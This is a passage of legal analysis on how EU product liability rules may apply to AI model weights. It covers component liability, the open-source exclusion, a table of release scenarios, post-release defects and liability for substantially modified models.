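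The argument for software fits the directive's purpose better, but its wording does not settle the matter.

A developer may be liable even if weights alone are not a product, because the directive also covers the manufacturer of a defective component, which can be intangible. Suppose a developer supplies its weights to a business that builds them into a medical chatbot, and the chatbot gives a patient a dangerous dose because of a flaw in the weights. The patient could claim against the business and, if the weights count as a component, against the developer. The developer could argue that information does not become a component merely because a product uses it. That argument is fairly weak, since the recitals give the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a digital service that can make a product's manufacturer liable.

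#### The exclusion for open-source software

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting such software on a public repository is not in itself commercial. Supplying it for a price is commercial, and so is supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

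The exclusion covers software, so a developer that relies on it for weights has to give up the argument that weights are information. The recitals also describe open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which people can freely use, change and redistribute. Most open-weight releases would not fully meet this description.

| Release | Likely position of the model's developer |
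|---|---|
| A university posts weights and code for free, with no limits on use | Excluded |
| A company posts weights for free and uses downloaders' contact details for marketing | Not excluded, so liable for defects if the weights are a product or component |
| A company sells downloads | The same |
| A company sells online access | Liable for defects in the system |
| A manufacturer builds the university's weights into a product it sells | The university is not liable, but the manufacturer is |

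A company that posts its weights for free and sells hosted access to the same model can keep the AI Act's open-source exemption, but a court could easily find that the free release is part of its business.

#### Defects after release

A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defense if the defect comes from software, or a lack of safety updates, still within its control. A developer that hosts its model can correct it for all users at once, so the developer would have trouble denying control.

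The developer of an open-weight model can publish corrected weights but cannot make anyone install them, so people who already have the defective weights may go on using them. The recitals exclude liability where a product's owner fails to install an update that the manufacturer has supplied, so publishing a correction promptly should give the developer some protection.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. A business that fine-tunes downloaded weights, removes their safeguards and sells the result would be liable for the harm this causes. The original developer could still be liable for a defect in the original weights.
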